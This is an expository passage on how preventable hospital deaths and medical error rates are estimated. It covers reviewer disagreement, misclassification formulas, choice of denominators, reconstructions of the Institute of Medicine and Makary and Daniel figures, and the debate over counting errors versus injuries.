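Lucian Leape, who had worked on the Harvard study and *To Err is Human*, rejected the 0.5% figure. In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001), he calls it ethically indefensible to discount an error because the patient would soon have died anyway. He also considers such discounting irrelevant to safety, because people analyse accidents to protect future patients. Leaving an infection untreated could kill a healthy patient as well as a dying one.

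This is a strong objection to using survival to decide which errors to fix. Survival still matters for some counts, because an estimate of the years of life lost to bad care depends on how long patients would otherwise have lived. The objection also applies only to the last step in the table, from 1.3% to 0.5%. Most of the fall comes in earlier steps, so Leape's criticisms of the methods matter more to the size of the estimate.

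Leape points out that the patients were mostly elderly veterans and that few had several reviews. He says that 59 had only one, but the correct figure is 49, which matches his statement that 62 had more than one. Six per cent of 111 is about seven deaths, so in his view the estimate of 0.5% rests on seven patients. That is slightly too simple, because Hayward and Hofer weighted the sample and combined percentage estimates from all the reviews. But a handful of cases did have a large influence.

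Leape also consulted two Harvard statisticians, who thought that some of the calculations would produce falsely low results. One was converting percentages into the logarithm of the odds before averaging. Suppose three reviewers put the chance of prevention at 1% and a fourth puts it at 50%. The ordinary average is about 13%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a percentage gives about 3%. The lower figure is better if the fourth reviewer was careless and worse if that reviewer noticed something the others missed, and the ratings alone can't show which happened.

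Leape suspects the reviewers wanted to show that things weren't as bad as people said. But they did their work in the late 1990s, and Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that the study began long before the Institute of Medicine's report made deaths from error a national controversy. The reviewers could have known about the Harvard figures from 1991, so Leape could be right, but his suspicion is weaker than he suggests.

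He notes that the unadjusted 6% is close to the 8% he gives for the Harvard study, and says that newspapers could have reported it as confirmation. But the Harvard study relied on similar judgements by two physicians, with a third when they disagreed. If this kind of review overestimates preventable deaths, the two figures would be close because both studies have the same fault.

### Fewer than 1%, or 17%?

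Manaseki-Holland, Hofer and colleagues later reanalysed the 111 American deaths together with 191 deaths of British patients over 65 with breathing problems. Twenty-two British doctors had written 653 reviews. A single review had a reliability of 0.23 in the American sample and 0.27 in the British one, so roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings came from real differences between deaths. The rest came from some reviewers being stricter than others and from unexplained inconsistency.

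When they removed this noise statistically, the middle half of the British percentages narrowed from between 3% and 28% to between 7% and 18%. The median rose only from 10% to 11%. But almost no deaths remained above 50%, and the share judged probably or definitely preventable fell below 1% of deaths in both countries.

The average British percentage was 17.5%. Taken literally, this means that better care would have saved about 33 of the 191 patients, even if nobody can say which. The result above therefore doesn't show that better care would have saved fewer than 1% of them, because many small chances can add up to a large number of preventable deaths without any one death passing 50%.

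Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether one in ten of the patients whom reviewers rate at 10% would really have lived with better care. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues know of no evidence that they would. Doctors are poor at estimating absolute chances of survival, and they judge care more harshly after a bad outcome. The authors think the ratings can at best rank deaths from less to more preventable, and suggest asking reviewers how good the care was instead. Reviewers would then not have to imagine whether the patient could have survived, but hospitals could no longer use the answers to count preventable deaths.

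### Four reviews for every death

Kobewka and colleagues reviewed every death at The Ottawa Hospital over about three months in 2013. A doctor and a nurse went through each record and noted anything that staff could have done better, and a second doctor combined their notes into a summary. Thirteen doctors then rated the 480 summaries for preventability from 0 to 100, with four ratings for each summary. Four fifths of the 1,920 ratings were zero.

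Reviewers often disagreed about the deaths rated above zero. One patient over 65, who had just had pneumonia and a bowel infection, developed shoulder pain and low blood pressure and died within a day. One reviewer suspected a perforated bowel that nobody had investigated. The four ratings were 0, 10, 85 and 100. Reviewers also differed in strictness. Although they received their cases at random, one reviewer gave more than 10 points to 36% of the deaths and another to only 5%.

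Kobewka also included ten invented cases among the real ones, five written to be highly preventable and five to be clearly unpreventable. All 13 reviewers rated one of the preventable cases at 90 or above, and it was the only one of the five in which staff had done something harmful. In the other four, staff had failed to do something, and the ratings for one ran from 0 to 95. It is easier to imagine removing a harmful act than to imagine what a missing treatment would have achieved. One case is weak evidence for such a general difference, but it fits the reluctance of the Global Trigger Tool's developers to count omissions.

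The single-reviewer reliability was only 0.14. Kobewka and colleagues say that averaging four reviewers raised it to 0.68, but this looks like a mistake. If one reviewer has reliability r, the standard formula for the average of k reviewers is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.14 and k = 4, this is 0.56 / 1.42, or 0.39. With k = 13, it is 1.82 / 2.68, or 0.68. The study had thirteen reviewers in total, so somebody may have entered that number instead of four. Neither the article nor Kobewka's thesis explains the figure. If 0.39 is right, most of the variation between the four-reviewer averages was noise.

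The researchers tried to account for noise in the ratings by using *latent class analysis*. This method assumes that deaths belong to a few hidden groups and finds the group sizes and rating patterns that best reproduce the actual ratings. The researchers choose the number of groups and name them afterwards. With two groups, 8.4% of deaths fell into one that they called "possibly preventable". Even for a death in that group, a reviewer had only a 25% chance of giving a rating above 50, and a 50% chance of giving one of 25 or less.

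The result also depended on how the researchers summarised the ratings:

| Summary of the same 1,920 ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of ratings above 50 | 2.7% |
| Average rating | 5.7% |
| "Possibly preventable" group, with two groups and four bands of ratings | 8.4% |
| The same, with two groups and six bands | 14.6% |
| The same, with three groups and four bands | 1.1% |

The groups don't have quite the same meaning in each version, so the last three figures aren't estimates of the same quantity. But quoting only "8.4% of deaths were possibly preventable" would give a false impression of precision.

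Few of these patients had long to live. The researchers classed 31 deaths as possibly preventable. For only four of these, at least half the reviewers thought both that action in the hospital could have prevented the death and that the patient would probably have been alive three months later. Those four were under 1% of all the deaths studied and about 0.03% of admissions.

### Why imprecise reviewers inflate rare events

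Suppose that 10 of 1,000 deaths are truly preventable, and that a reviewer recognises 80% of these (the *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 95% of the others (the *specificity*). The reviewer flags 8 of the 10 preventable deaths and 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The total is about 58, nearly six times the true number, and only about one in seven of the flagged deaths was preventable.

If p is the true share of preventable deaths, the share that the reviewer reports is:

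apparent rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the preventable deaths that the reviewer catches, and the second is the false alarms. For the example, this is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0575, or 5.75%. The rate is too high because there are 99 chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to miss a preventable death. When preventable deaths are common, the same reviewer reports too few:

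| True rate | Preventable deaths caught | False alarms | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80% | 4.95% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 4.00% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 16.00% | 4.00% | 20.00% |
| 40% | 32.00% | 3.00% | 35.00% |

This reviewer's two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is 20%. When the true rate rises from 1% to 5%, the apparent rate rises by only 3 points, so a hospital with five times as many preventable deaths would appear to have only about one and a half times as many.

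Unreliable reviewers can undercount even a rare event if they are so cautious that they miss more cases than they falsely flag. In the Ottawa model, 8.4% of deaths were in the possibly preventable group, and reviewers identified them with a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 99.4%. The formula then gives an apparent rate of 2.7%, about a third of the group's size. Kobewka and colleagues still argue that unreliable reviews exaggerate preventable deaths, because they believe that only some of that group was truly preventable. That belief is reasonable, but the model doesn't show how many of the deaths were.

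Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can run the formula backwards. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator*, as statisticians call the result, subtracts the expected false alarms and rescales what remains, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* reviews its use in epidemiology:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an apparent rate of 5.75%, this returns the correct 1%. But assuming a specificity of 96% instead of 95% gives 2.3%, and assuming 94% gives a negative number. Researchers can measure the specificity of a blood test by comparing it with a better test, but there is no better test for preventability, so they have to infer reviewers' accuracy from how the reviewers disagree.

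### What more reviewers can repair

In *Overestimating outcome rates*, Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) reviewed the literature and ran simulations. They showed that researchers can get seriously wrong rates if they ignore such measurement error. They also found that most estimates of preventable deaths in American hospitals relied on only one to three reviewers per case.

Using more reviewers helps if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three reviewers, each with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, judge every death, and a death counts as preventable only if at least two of them say it was. The majority judgment then has a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 99.3%, so a true rate of 1% appears as 1.6%, compared with 5.75% with a single reviewer.

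The share of deaths judged preventable also depends on how many reviewers must agree. Dubois and Brook (1988), in *Preventable deaths*, had three physicians review each of 182 deaths from stroke, pneumonia or heart attack. They found 27% preventable if two of the three had to agree, but 14% if all three did. Requiring unanimity excludes more deaths wrongly judged preventable, but it also excludes any preventable death that one reviewer misses.

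Judging one particular death reliably takes many reviewers. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that if a single review has a reliability of 0.25, 12 independent reviews are needed to reach 0.8. At Ottawa's reliability of 0.14, the same formula requires 25. Researchers who want only a hospital average can use fewer reviews of each death because they also average across deaths, but they then need enough deaths. When the British government planned to rank about 160 English hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year, Abel and Lyratzopoulos pointed out that if 5% were preventable, there would be fewer than one preventable death per hospital, a problem that extra reviewers for the same 2,000 deaths would not solve.

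Discussion between reviewers is a poor substitute for independent reviews. Kobewka cites studies in which reviewers agreed more after discussing a case but were no more accurate. Training also has limits. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large review of English hospital records, the researchers trained their reviewers and gave them a standard form and access to expert advice, but pairs of reviewers were still only moderately reliable.

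Extra reviewers cannot correct a mistake that they all make. Suppose that 1% of deaths were preventable and that, in 4% of the rest, a minor lapse in the record looks decisive to every reviewer because they know that the patient died. Even a hundred reviewers taking a vote would then report that about 5% of deaths were preventable, and their near-perfect agreement would make that figure look more trustworthy than it is.

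Adding reviewers also doesn't settle which standard of care to use. A hundred reviewers who imagine ideal care will say that a Saturday blood test would have protected the child's kidneys, but a hundred who are told to assume what her hospital could have done that day will say that nothing would have.

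## How the choice of unit changes the reported rate

When reviewers disagree about whether harm was preventable, the reported rate can change several-fold. The choice of unit and denominator can change it more than a thousandfold, even if they agree about every case.

### One group of patients, twelve rates

Bates, Boyle and colleagues (1995), in *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events*, looked for drug errors and drug injuries on three medical wards of a Boston hospital over 51 days. Pharmacists reported errors, a nurse read every patient's chart, and the researchers reviewed all the medication sheets. The wards had 379 admissions and 1,704 patient-days, and doctors wrote 10,070 drug orders.

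| | Number | Per 100 admissions | Per 100 patient-days | Per 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medication errors** | 530 | 140 | 31 | 5.3 |
| **Potential adverse drug events** | 35 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| **Adverse drug events** | 25 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| **Preventable adverse drug events** | 5 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Over 51 days on these wards, there were 106 errors for every preventable injury and about 27 orders for every admission. Dividing errors by admissions gives 140 per 100 admissions, while dividing preventable injuries by orders gives 0.05 per 100 orders. Both rates are correct, but the first is about 2,800 times the second (106 × 26.6).

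A patient about to enter hospital would want the rate per admission, while a pharmacist checking how reliably the hospital handles prescriptions would want the rate per order. A rate of 5.3 errors per 100 orders doesn't mean that 5.3% of orders were wrong, because one order can lead to several errors, and a dose can be missed even when the order was correct. Of the errors, 53% involved at least one missing dose, and leaving those out would cut the rate from 140 to about 66 per 100 admissions.

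The errors and injuries were also mostly separate events. Only five of the 530 errors caused an injury, and 20 of the 25 injuries happened without an error. If all 35 potential adverse drug events were among the errors, as the usual definition implies, about 490 errors neither hurt anyone nor had much potential to.

The unit also affects how useful a remedy appears. Bates, Boyle and colleagues estimated that computerised ordering could have prevented 84% of the errors that didn't involve missing doses, but only three of the five preventable injuries (60%), or 12% of all 25 drug injuries. A hospital that bought the software would see a large improvement if it counted errors, but would have trouble telling the improvement from chance if it counted all drug injuries.

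### Three Boston studies that agree and disagree

The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) gives results for this study and two others that Bates led in Boston. One is the study of 4,031 admissions that measured how often staff intercepted errors. The other, from 1993, lasted 37 days.

| | Adverse drug events per 100 admissions | Per 1,000 patient-days | Share judged preventable | Preventable events per 100 admissions |
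|---|---|---|---|---|
| **37-day study (1993)** | 6.4 | 9.1 | 56% | 3.6 |
| **4,031 admissions (1995)** | 6.5 | 11.5 | 28% | 1.8 |
| **379 admissions (1995)** | 6.6 | 14.7 | 20% | 1.3 |

The three rates of injury per admission are almost identical. Per patient-day, the rate in the study of 379 admissions is about 60% higher than in the 1993 study because its patients had shorter stays. The figures imply an average of about 4.5 days, compared with 7 in the 1993 study. But the 1993 study has the highest rate of preventable injuries, nearly three times that of the study of 379 admissions.

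These differences don't show which wards were safer, because the two small studies found only 15 and 5 preventable injuries, and the 1993 study included surgical, obstetric and intensive care patients. The 6.5 in the middle row is an extrapolation to the hospitals' non-obstetric admissions. The researchers actually found 247 injuries in 4,031 admissions, which is 6.1 per 100.

### Counting injuries or injured patients

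Nearly three decades later, *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) measured injuries of all kinds, not just those from drugs, in a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses screened the records, and physicians judged the possible adverse events.

| What they counted | Number | Per 100 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 978 | 34.8 |
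| Admissions with at least one adverse event | about 663 | 23.6 |
| Adverse events that were serious or worse | 316 | 11.2 |
| Preventable adverse events | 222 | 7.9 |
| Admissions with at least one preventable adverse event | 191 | 6.8 |
| Admissions with a preventable adverse event that was serious or worse | 29 | 1.0 |
| Deaths from adverse events | 7 | 0.25 |
| Preventable deaths | 1 | 0.04 |

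A journalist could use the same records to report that hospitals injure one patient in four or that one patient in 2,809 dies a preventable death. Every row has the same denominator, so the rates differ only because the researchers counted different things.

There were 34.8 adverse events per 100 admissions, but only 23.6% of admissions had at least one, because the affected patients had about 1.5 events each. Unlike the share of patients affected, the event rate can exceed 100 per 100 admissions, as the error rate in Boston did. The two measures can also change independently. Suppose two wards each have 30 injuries per 100 admissions. If 30 patients on the first ward have one injury each and ten frail patients on the second have three each, the share of patients injured is 30% on the first and 10% on the second. If staff on the second ward prevented repeat injuries, its injury rate could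 fall by two thirds while the share of patients injured stayed at 10%.

Adding up the admissions in each severity category can overstate how many involved an injury, because an admission with injuries of more than one severity is counted more than once. According to The Hospitalist, 523 admissions involved an injury in the mildest category, 211 a serious one, 34 a life-threatening one and 7 a fatal one. These add up to 775, but only 663 admissions involved any injury.

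### Rebuilding the Institute of Medicine's 98,000

Estimates of national deaths are more fragile than these rates, because researchers get them by multiplying several uncertain numbers. In *To Err is Human*, Kohn and colleagues estimated that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. They based the higher figure on the Harvard study of New York and the lower one on the study of Utah and Colorado. They cite their sources but don't show the calculation. Their chapter does give the numbers needed to attempt it:

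| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital admissions in 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Share with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| *Adverse events* | *1,243,000* | *974,000* |
| Share of adverse events that led to death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| *Deaths after adverse events* | *169,000* | *64,000* |
| Share of adverse events judged preventable | 58% | 53% |
| **Preventable deaths, by this calculation** | **98,000** | **34,000** |
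| **Preventable deaths, as published** | **98,000** | **44,000** |

The New York numbers reproduce the published figure almost exactly, but the Utah and Colorado numbers fall 10,000 short of the published 44,000 preventable deaths. They imply about 64,000 deaths a year from all adverse events, 53% of them preventable, and that share would have to be 68% to reach 44,000. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Studdert, Brennan and Thomas, 2000), by the investigators who ran the Utah and Colorado study, supports the 64,000 total, estimating that their rates implied no more than 65,000 American deaths a year from all adverse events.

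Two guesses at the method give about 44,000. The Institute may have used a separate death rate for preventable events. A rate of 8.5% would give 44,000, and it is plausible because it lies between the 6.6% for all adverse events and the 8.8% for negligent ones. Alternatively, somebody may have used New York's 3.7% by mistake, which gives about 43,500. The chapter's opening summary does swap the two states' rates, although the main text gives them correctly. The chapter doesn't confirm either guess. Sox and Woloshin (2000), in *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, checked the Institute's sources and related articles but couldn't confirm its death figures, and described the method behind the 44,000 as unknown.

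### What each factor assumes

Reproducing the 98,000 figure shows only that the multiplication is right. The number of admissions is the least doubtful factor, but applying New York's rates to every admission assumes that New York in 1984 was typical of the country in 1997. Studdert and colleagues doubted this. New York City had large poor areas and relied heavily on teaching hospitals, and American health care had changed a great deal since 1984.

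Studdert and colleagues say the difference between the two adverse event rates, 3.7% and 2.9%, isn't statistically significant. Many of the New York injuries came from care before the sampled admission, so some of the 98,000 would have died in hospital from errors made elsewhere.

The share of adverse events that led to death was twice as high in New York as in Utah and Colorado, which accounts for most of the gap between 98,000 and 34,000. Care may have been better in the two western states. But Studdert and colleagues also changed how they trained reviewers. Because a severe injury can distort judgements about care, they taught reviewers to separate severity from cause and negligence. If this made reviewers less willing to attribute deaths to care, the training explains part of the difference. The lower rate is also based on only about 39 deaths, which is 6.6% of the 587 adverse events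 the reviewers found in Utah and Colorado.

In New York, "led to death" included cases in which care only partly caused the death or shortened life very slightly, such as that of a comatose cancer patient who might have lived a few more hours or days. The calculation counts each of these cases as one full death.

The last factor, 58%, is the share of *all* adverse events that involved an error. Multiplying deaths by it assumes that fatal injuries were preventable as often as nonfatal ones. The data on negligence suggest that they were preventable more often. In New York, negligence accounted for about 28% of adverse events but roughly 7,000 of the 13,000 deaths, or 54%. If preventability followed the same pattern, the estimate of 98,000 preventable deaths would be too low. Lucian Leape argued similarly in 1993, estimating that 78% of deaths were preventable. Applied to 180,000 deaths from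 medical care, this gives about 140,000 preventable deaths. But reviewers judge care more harshly when the patient dies, so the higher share could partly reflect hindsight. Sox and Woloshin add that the original studies didn't define preventable adverse events or formally test whether reviewers agreed about them.

Kohn and colleagues give reasons why their estimate may be too low. The original studies left out injuries below a certain severity, which has little effect on a count of deaths, but they also left out errors that nobody wrote down. If a doctor missed a diagnosis and never realised it, the record would show no error. Nobody knows how many deaths were missed this way, or whether they outnumber the deaths that reviewers wrongly blamed on care.

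### How 35 deaths became 250,000 a year

Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, published a much higher estimate of 251,454 deaths a year from medical error in American hospitals, which would make error the country's third leading cause of death. They calculated preventable deaths as a share of admissions in each of four earlier studies, averaged the four percentages and multiplied the result by 35.4 million admissions.

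| Source | Admissions | Deaths listed | Share treated as preventable | Preventable deaths as a share of admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGrades, 2000–02 | 37 million | 389,576 | All | 0.71% |
| HHS OIG, 2008 | 838 | 12 | 44% | 0.62% |
| Classen and colleagues, 2004 | 795 | 9 | All | 1.13% |
| Landrigan and colleagues, 2002–07 | 2,341 | 14 | 63% | 0.38% |
| **Average** | | | | **0.71%** |

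The second row shows how a count of deaths to which adverse events contributed was converted into an estimate of deaths caused by error. HHS OIG's reviewers found that adverse events had contributed to the deaths of 12 of 838 patients, or 1.4%. They judged 44% of all the adverse events in the study, fatal or not, to be preventable. Makary and Daniel multiplied the two percentages to get 0.62%, equivalent to about five deaths among the 838 patients, though the calculation doesn't identify which five. They then applied 0.62% to the whole country and got 219,579 deaths a year.

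Classen and colleagues did not separate preventable adverse events from others, but Makary and Daniel counted all nine deaths as preventable. A death from an unforeseeable reaction to the right drug would therefore count as a death from error. If Makary and Daniel had applied the preventable share from the other record reviews, 44% or 63%, this row would have fallen from 1.13% to between 0.50% and 0.71%, and the national total to between about 195,000 and 214,000.

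Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, object that most of the source studies had no stated method for deciding whether an injury caused a death. They imagine a patient in intensive care whose organs are failing because of sepsis. Doctors give him an antibiotic to which he is known to be allergic, and he gets a rash. They change the drug, but he dies of organ failure a week later. The rash was a preventable adverse event, but it probably didn't kill him. Landrigan and colleagues did consider cause, since their reviewers judged that 14 adverse events had "caused or contributed to" a death. But a contribution can be very small, and the national estimate counts it as a whole death.

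The three record reviews contain only 35 deaths between them, which makes national estimates based on them unstable. In the Massachusetts study, reviewers judged one death preventable in 2,809 admissions, which scales up to about 12,600 deaths a year across 35.4 million admissions. If they had judged one more death preventable, the estimate would have doubled. If they had treated all seven deaths in the study as preventable, as Makary and Daniel did with Classen's nine, it would have been about 88,000.

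The samples also differed from the population. HHS OIG studied Medicare patients, most of them over 65. Shojania and Dixon-Woods point out that birth is the most common reason for a hospital stay in the United States, accounting for about a tenth of admissions. Newborns are at much lower risk than old people with several diseases, but the estimate applies the same chance of a fatal error to both.

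HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings, estimated deaths from billing data instead of reading patient records. It counted each kind of complication and multiplied the count by an estimate of how often that kind causes death. eWeek reported that two categories missing from the Institute of Medicine's analysis, failure to rescue and unexpected death in low-risk patients, accounted for three quarters of the deaths. The second category is defined by the death itself, so a count of these deaths can't show whether errors caused them.

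The 389,576 HealthGrades deaths in Makary and Daniel's table are 1.05% of 37 million admissions, not 0.71%. Shojania and Dixon-Woods treat the 389,576 deaths as a yearly total and point out that it would be more than half of all hospital deaths. But the 37 million admissions cover three years, so the deaths probably do too. HealthGrades's national estimate was about 195,000 a year, roughly a quarter of hospital deaths.

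Makary and Daniel argue that their total is probably too low, because records omit many errors and the studies cover only deaths in hospital. They also note that it is consistent with James's estimate, in *A New, Evidence-based Estimate of Patient Harms* (2013), of at least 210,000 preventable deaths a year and probably more than 400,000. That agreement adds little support, because James used mostly the same studies.

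### Dying with an injury or dying of it

Very sick patients are more likely to suffer complications and more likely to die even without them. Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite a study of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital. Patients who caught it already had an 8.0% risk of death beforehand, compared with 1.8% for those who didn't catch it. Blaming the infection for the whole difference in deaths would greatly exaggerate its effect.

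How ill patients were may explain only part of the higher death rate among those with adverse events. *Hospital deaths and adverse events in Brazil* found that the odds of death were 11.4 times as high for patients with a preventable adverse event as for those without, and 8.2 times as high after adjustment for patients' risk. This is evidence that injuries contribute to deaths, though the adjustment may have missed some of what made these patients so ill.

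Calling error the third leading cause of death also mixes two ways of counting. The official ranking lists diseases, such as heart disease, and definite causes, such as suicide. A patient with heart disease who dies after a drug overdose might be counted under heart disease in the ranking and again in the estimate of deaths from error. Shojania and Dixon-Woods compare this with assigning many deaths from heart disease, stroke and kidney failure to diabetes, which would move diabetes up the ranking.

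### What share of hospital deaths is preventable?

A rate per admission is easier to judge as a share of deaths. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, or 2% of 35.4 million admissions. If error kills 0.71% of patients admitted, it accounts for 0.71 / 2.0, or about 36%, of hospital deaths.

Reviewers who examine deaths directly usually find far fewer preventable deaths. Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite four studies in which reviewers judged under 5% of deaths to be preventable, typically 1% to 3%. In the largest, the review of English hospital records, reviewers thought 3.6% of deaths had at least a 50% chance of being avoidable. The same share of American hospital deaths would be about 25,000 a year, a tenth of Makary and Daniel's figure. Shojania later suggested about 2%, and Healthy Debate (2019) gives a corresponding range of 15,000 to 35,000 deaths a year.

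These lower estimates are better evidence about deaths, because someone assessed whether better care would have prevented each one. But "under 5%" slightly oversimplifies the findings. Hayward and Hofer's study, one of the four, found 6.0% before adjusting for disagreement, and one of the studies behind Shojania's later estimate found 5.2%. Kobewka and colleagues cite earlier estimates of between 6% and 27% of deaths. The 27% figure comes from Dubois and Brook, who looked at deaths from only three conditions.

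The 50% cut-off leaves out deaths that better care had a smaller chance of preventing, so 25,000 could be too low. But for 250,000 to be right, more than a third of hospital deaths would have to be preventable, and none of these direct reviews found a share that high.

### When two published rates may be compared

Differences in denominators are the easiest to correct, because anyone can recalculate the rates on the same basis if the studies publish their numbers of events, admissions and patient-days. Differences in units are harder to reconcile because the ratio of errors to injuries varies. In Boston, 0.9% of medication errors caused an injury, but a hospital whose pharmacists catch more of the dangerous orders would have a lower share, so applying the Boston figure to its error count would overestimate its injuries.

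Two rates are comparable only if they both count events or both count affected patients, and if they use the same threshold for harm and the same rule for injuries that began before admission. When a study publishes its results by severity, readers can sometimes apply a common threshold themselves. In Massachusetts, two thirds of the adverse events were less than "serious", so counting only the serious ones would cut the rate to a third.

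Two error rates are comparable only if the researchers also searched equally hard for errors. The Institute of Medicine's 2007 review lists prescribing error rates from 0.61 to 53 per 1,000 orders, an 87-fold range for nominally the same unit and the same denominator. In the study with the lowest rate, pharmacists reviewed written orders. The highest rate is from the Boston wards, where researchers also read the charts and asked staff for reports. The Institute apparently counted all 530 Boston errors as prescribing errors, although more than half involved missing doses, so the unit isn't quite the same either.

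The reported rate of errors in giving drugs varies even more with the method of detection. Observers who watched nurses give drugs on general wards found errors in 2.4% to 14.9% of doses, while prompted reports at a Florida hospital identified 5.8 errors per 1,000 admissions. If each patient receives 50 doses during a stay, even 2.4% means 1,200 errors per 1,000 admissions, about 200 times the Florida rate. Voluntary reports also miss injuries. In one hospital study that Kohn and colleagues describe, staff had reported the injuries of only 3 of 54 patients harmed by drugs. A hospital that adopts a more thorough method of detection will therefore seem to become much more dangerous.

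Rates of preventable harm are comparable only when similar reviewers apply the same standard of care. *Preventability of Severe Maternal Morbidity*, a review of studies of life-threatening complications in pregnancy and childbirth, found that an average of 31% of cases were "preventable" or "potentially preventable". The average was 48% when the count also included cases where care could merely have been better. In one study of severe bleeding, external reviewers judged 55% of cases preventable, while internal reviewers judged 22% preventable. A hospital that reviews its own cases could therefore look better than one that uses external reviewers, even if their care is identical.

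Researchers should compare similar patients or adjust for the differences, and they need enough events to rule out chance. A change from five preventable injuries to ten could easily be luck. Pooling many studies helps with chance but not with differences in method. *Preventable medication harm across health care settings* combines 81 studies of 285,687 patients and puts preventable harm from drugs at 3% of patients. I², a measure of inconsistency between studies, was 99%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation in their results. The 3% is therefore an average over very different patients and methods, and a hospital with a rate of 5% isn't necessarily less safe than average.

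By these rules, we can't conclude from the Harvard study's 3.7% and the Massachusetts study's 23.6% that hospitals became six times as dangerous between 1984 and 2018. Harvard's reviewers left out the milder injuries that the Massachusetts reviewers counted. Only the Harvard figure includes injuries from care before the admission, and only the Massachusetts study was limited to adults. Bates also told The Hospitalist that injuries are easier to find in electronic records than on paper. HHS OIG's harm rates for 2008 and 2018 are a fairer comparison because the same office studied Medicare patients discharged in October of both years. The small fall between those rates could be due to chance.

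## Whether to count errors or injuries

Even when two rates are comparable, a hospital still has to decide whether to count errors or injuries. In April 2002 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed two articles with opposite answers. Layde, Maas and colleagues (2002) argued for injuries in *Patient Safety Efforts Should Focus on Medical Injuries*, while McNutt, Abrams and Aron (2002) argued for errors in *Patient Safety Efforts Should Focus on Medical Errors*.

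### The case for injuries

Peter Layde co-directed an injury research centre in Wisconsin, and his group wanted hospitals to adopt the methods that had made roads and factories safer. They started from the premise that injuries are what matter to patients. This is hard to dispute, but injuries still may not be the best thing to count, because something can matter a great deal and be too rare to track.

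They also hold that injuries are easier to identify than errors, since doctors who read the same record may disagree about whether anyone made an error. The Harvard study partly supports this, because its reviewers agreed much better about adverse events than about negligence. But the Australian and American reviewers, using nearly the same written method, still differed threefold in the injuries they counted.

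Another premise is that counting injuries provokes less blame. Layde and colleagues point out that hospitals and doctors fear lawsuits if they report errors openly. But patients sue because they have been injured, not over a harmless overdose, so the same fear gives hospitals reasons to keep quiet about injuries too.

Their most important premise is that hospitals can prevent injuries without finding an error. In *Injury prevention model may improve patient safety*, an interview in Healthcare Risk Management, Layde said that safety staff should examine the whole chain of causes and fix the weakest link, which "may or may not be a person". In the interview's example, teaching people about drunk driving did little by itself to reduce road deaths, but deaths fell sharply after engineers made cars and roads safer. In the same way, a hospital could choose a less toxic antibiotic to protect the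 child whose kidneys were harmed by a correct dose of gentamicin, an injury that a count of errors would leave out.

Layde and colleagues add that anyone who studies only errors will miss most injuries. That was true of drug injuries on the Boston wards, but not of adverse events in the Harvard study, which found errors in more than half of them.

### The case for errors

McNutt and colleagues regard injuries as isolated results, and argue that errors in policy-making and organisation are their prime causes. They discuss a patient who died because a computer system wasn't working. A count of injuries would record this as one death. To prevent another, the hospital would have to find out, for example, whether anybody had planned for a breakdown. If nobody had, the hospital was just as badly prepared on the earlier days, when the count of injuries was zero.

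The best objection to Layde from those who would count errors is that injuries reveal a dangerous arrangement late, and only if somebody is unlucky. A hospital that waits for injuries can repeat the same bad decision for years.

Layde's side can reply that errors of policy are even harder to identify than wrong doses. A reviewer can compare a dose with the child's weight, but budgets and staffing plans rarely have such a standard, and after a death almost any decision to save money can look like an error. It may also be unnecessary to classify these decisions as errors. If a backup system would prevent enough deaths to justify its cost, the hospital should buy one, whether or not its managers were wrong to do without it.

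The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Layde was attacking what the interview calls the "name, blame, and shame approach", while McNutt and colleagues were mainly concerned with the errors of organisations. Both would have investigated the broken computer. A later study, *Excess Mortality Caused by Medical Injury*, describes the injury model as a complement to error reporting. The two sides disagree mainly about what a hospital should accept as evidence that it has become safer. A hospital that relies on error counts has to assume that fewer errors mean less harm.

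### Four periods in Boston

Computerised ordering, one of the remedies in Layde's interview, provides a test of that assumption. In *The Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry on Medication Error Prevention*, Bates, Teich and colleagues (1999) studied three medical wards for seven to ten weeks in each of four years. Doctors wrote orders by hand in the first period and used increasingly sophisticated software in the other three. The first period seems to be the same 51 days used to calculate the twelve rates for 379 admissions, because the numbers match.

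| Per 1,000 patient-days | Handwritten | Software, period 1 | Software, period 2 | Software, period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medication errors, excluding missed doses** | 142 | 51.2 | 74.0 | 26.6 |
| **Potential adverse drug events, intercepted** | 15.8 | 31.3 | 59.4 | 0.5 |
| **Potential adverse drug events, not intercepted** | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Adverse drug events** | 14.7 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 9.6 |

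Between the first and last columns, errors fell by 81% and injuries by about 35%, but the two often moved differently in between. When the software arrived, errors fell by 64% but the injury rate stayed the same. In the next period, errors rose by 45% while injuries fell by 28%.

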